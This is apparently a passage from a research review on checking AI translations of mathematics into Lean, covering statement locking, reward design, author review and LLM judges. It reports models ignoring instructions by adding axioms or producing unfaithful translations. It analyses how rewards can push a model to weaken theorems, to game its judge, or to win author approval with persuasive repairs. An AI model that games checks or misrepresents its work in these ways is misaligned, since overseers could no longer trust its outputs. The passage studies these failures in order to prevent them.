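Software can also lock a machine-written statement. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns claims about Rust programs into Lean theorems and requires the theorem in the finished proof to match the original byte for byte. Instead of cheating, an agent can return a theorem as false and give a reason, which may expose a bad translation. Locking the statement takes little effort, but it preserves any mistake already there, including a weakening that makes the theorem easier to prove.

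Restricting what a model can change is a stronger defence than telling it what not to change. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses both methods. Its prompt tells the prover not to add unproved assumptions, and the surrounding program keeps the theorem's header out of the prover's control. In other experiments, models often failed to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 to leave the formalization unchanged, but it added axioms in 12% of runs. The GPT-5.2 repair agent was told to preserve the meaning, but more than a quarter of its compiling translations were unfaithful.

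AIProver supports its rule against narrowed theorems with a reward. Ganesh defines a correct translation as one that neither adds assumptions nor drops conditions. To score a translation, the training program tries to prove that it implies the reference and that the reference implies it:

| Relation to the reference | Reward with incomplete proof | Reward with complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Neither implication proved | 0.15 | 0.30 |
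| One implication proved | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both implications proved | 0.50 | 0.90 to 1 |

The correct theorem with an unfinished proof scores 0.50, which is more than an unrelated theorem with a finished proof but less than a weakened theorem with a finished proof, which scores 0.60. The model therefore still gets a higher reward for weakening a theorem that it can't prove as stated. A penalty for modified statements, such as GAR's, has the same flaw if it is too small. Withholding the extra reward for a proof until both implications succeed would remove this incentive, but the model would then learn less from partial successes.

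This reward also needs a reference formalization for every problem. Ganesh got references for 18,757 training problems by taking existing theorems from Lean libraries and having a language model write the informal versions. This is much cheaper than paying experts to formalize problems, but if an informal version is wrong, the reward penalizes a translator that follows it faithfully.

When a source is unclear, its author is the best person to ask. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that reviews a research paper before translating it into Lean. If a sentence has several plausible readings and the context doesn't settle the matter, the system stops and asks the author. It also needs the author's approval for any repair that would substantially change a main result.

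The system's developers tried it on one of their own papers, about the effects of treatments in extreme events. Five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The system also made 94 readings explicit and raised four further questions that only the authors could settle. In one result, a formula gave 3/2 for an example whose true value was 3/4. The authors kept the formula and added conditions under which it holds. An autoformalizer that added the same conditions without asking would have weakened the statement, even though the resulting theorem is true.

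This defence requires the author's attention, and an author who approves 94 readings without much thought is no stricter than a lenient judge. The author approves ordinary mathematical text, which AI reviewers then compare with the Lean statements, so an author who doesn't read Lean still depends on a judge for that comparison. If a developer trained the system on authors' approvals, it might learn to win approval by presenting convenient repairs persuasively.

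### Translators that are better than their judge

Autoformalizers now make far fewer mistakes, which is the strongest reason to think the risk is shrinking. When GPT-5.2 judged textbook translations by the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% of its own. Two AI models reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors.

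This fits the earlier formula for the share of rejections that are real errors. For a judge whose false acceptance rate $m$ and false rejection rate $f$ are both 10%, the share falls from 79% to 8% as the unfaithful share $e$ of compiling translations falls from 30% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues also show that the share of rejections that are real errors drops below one half when $e < f/(1-m+f)$, which is 10% for this judge.

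If such a judge supplied the reward and only 1% of translations were unfaithful, 92% of the translations it rejected would be faithful. It would pass 89.2% of all translations, so GRPO would give each accepted translation an advantage of about +0.35 and each rejected one about −2.87. If the wrong rejections were random, training would still move in the right direction, because the average advantage would be slightly above zero for faithful translations and about −2.55 for unfaithful ones.

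Many of GPT-5.2's wrong rejections were systematic. Zhang and colleagues had it grade each rejected translation five more times, and 37 of the 50 that the review had not classified as errors stayed rejected. (For 2 of the 4 real errors, most of the new grades were acceptances.) The largest group, 20 of the 50, wrote the statement in Lean in an equivalent but unusual way. Repeatedly penalising such translations would teach an autoformalizer to avoid correct but unusual encodings.

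Often this would only make translations more alike, but it could do more harm where the familiar version is wrong. One rejected translation, about orthogonal matrices, correctly used `IsUnit A` to say that a matrix has an inverse. GPT-5.2 gave it 6 out of 10, the same grade it had given the older translation about matrix groups, which is false because it omits invertibility. These grades therefore did not reward an autoformalizer for including the condition.

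The judge was also inconsistent when the source was wrong. For three false textbook statements, it gave a score of 10 to GPT-6 Astra's literal translations and rejected Claude Opus 5.5's repairs. For a fourth, it accepted the repair and rejected the literal version. A model trained on these verdicts would not learn a clear rule for handling mistakes in the source.

Requiring a second judge to agree before penalising a translation would help a little. When Zhang and colleagues counted only translations that Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected, all 4 real errors remained, along with 29 of the 49 other rejections that Sonnet graded. The share of rejections that were real errors rose from 7% to 12%. But this rule accepts a translation if either judge does, so it gives an optimiser more ways to get a translation accepted.

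The study provides good evidence that these models rarely make errors that GPT-5.2 can detect, but it did not review the 378 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If the judge misses 10% of errors, the 4 errors it caught imply fewer than one missed error among those 378. If training had taught a model to make only errors that the judge misses 95% of the time, the same 4 would imply about 76. A low count of real errors among rejections could therefore mean either that a translator is excellent or that it has learned to exploit the judge.

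The first explanation is much more likely here, because Zhang and colleagues did not train either model against GPT-5.2. Greater ability also doesn't necessarily make exploitation worse, as Gao and colleagues found with larger chatbots. But we can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' results what would happen if a developer used GPT-5.2's verdicts to reward these models.

Error rates are less certain on harder material. An expert audit of Liang's 20 formalized research papers found 473 of 494 items faithful, an error rate of about 4%. On AIProver's test problems, Ganesh reports that Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, an older model than Opus 5.5, produced compiling translations for 92.2% of problems but correct ones for only 41.9%. The two studies used different systems, problems and standards, and Ganesh's requirement that a translation pass four comparisons probably rejects some correct ones.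 Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If the 4% error rate is typical, about 70% of its rejections would be wrong. If the error rate is closer to one half, at least nine out of ten rejections would be right, and the judge would still be useful as a filter.
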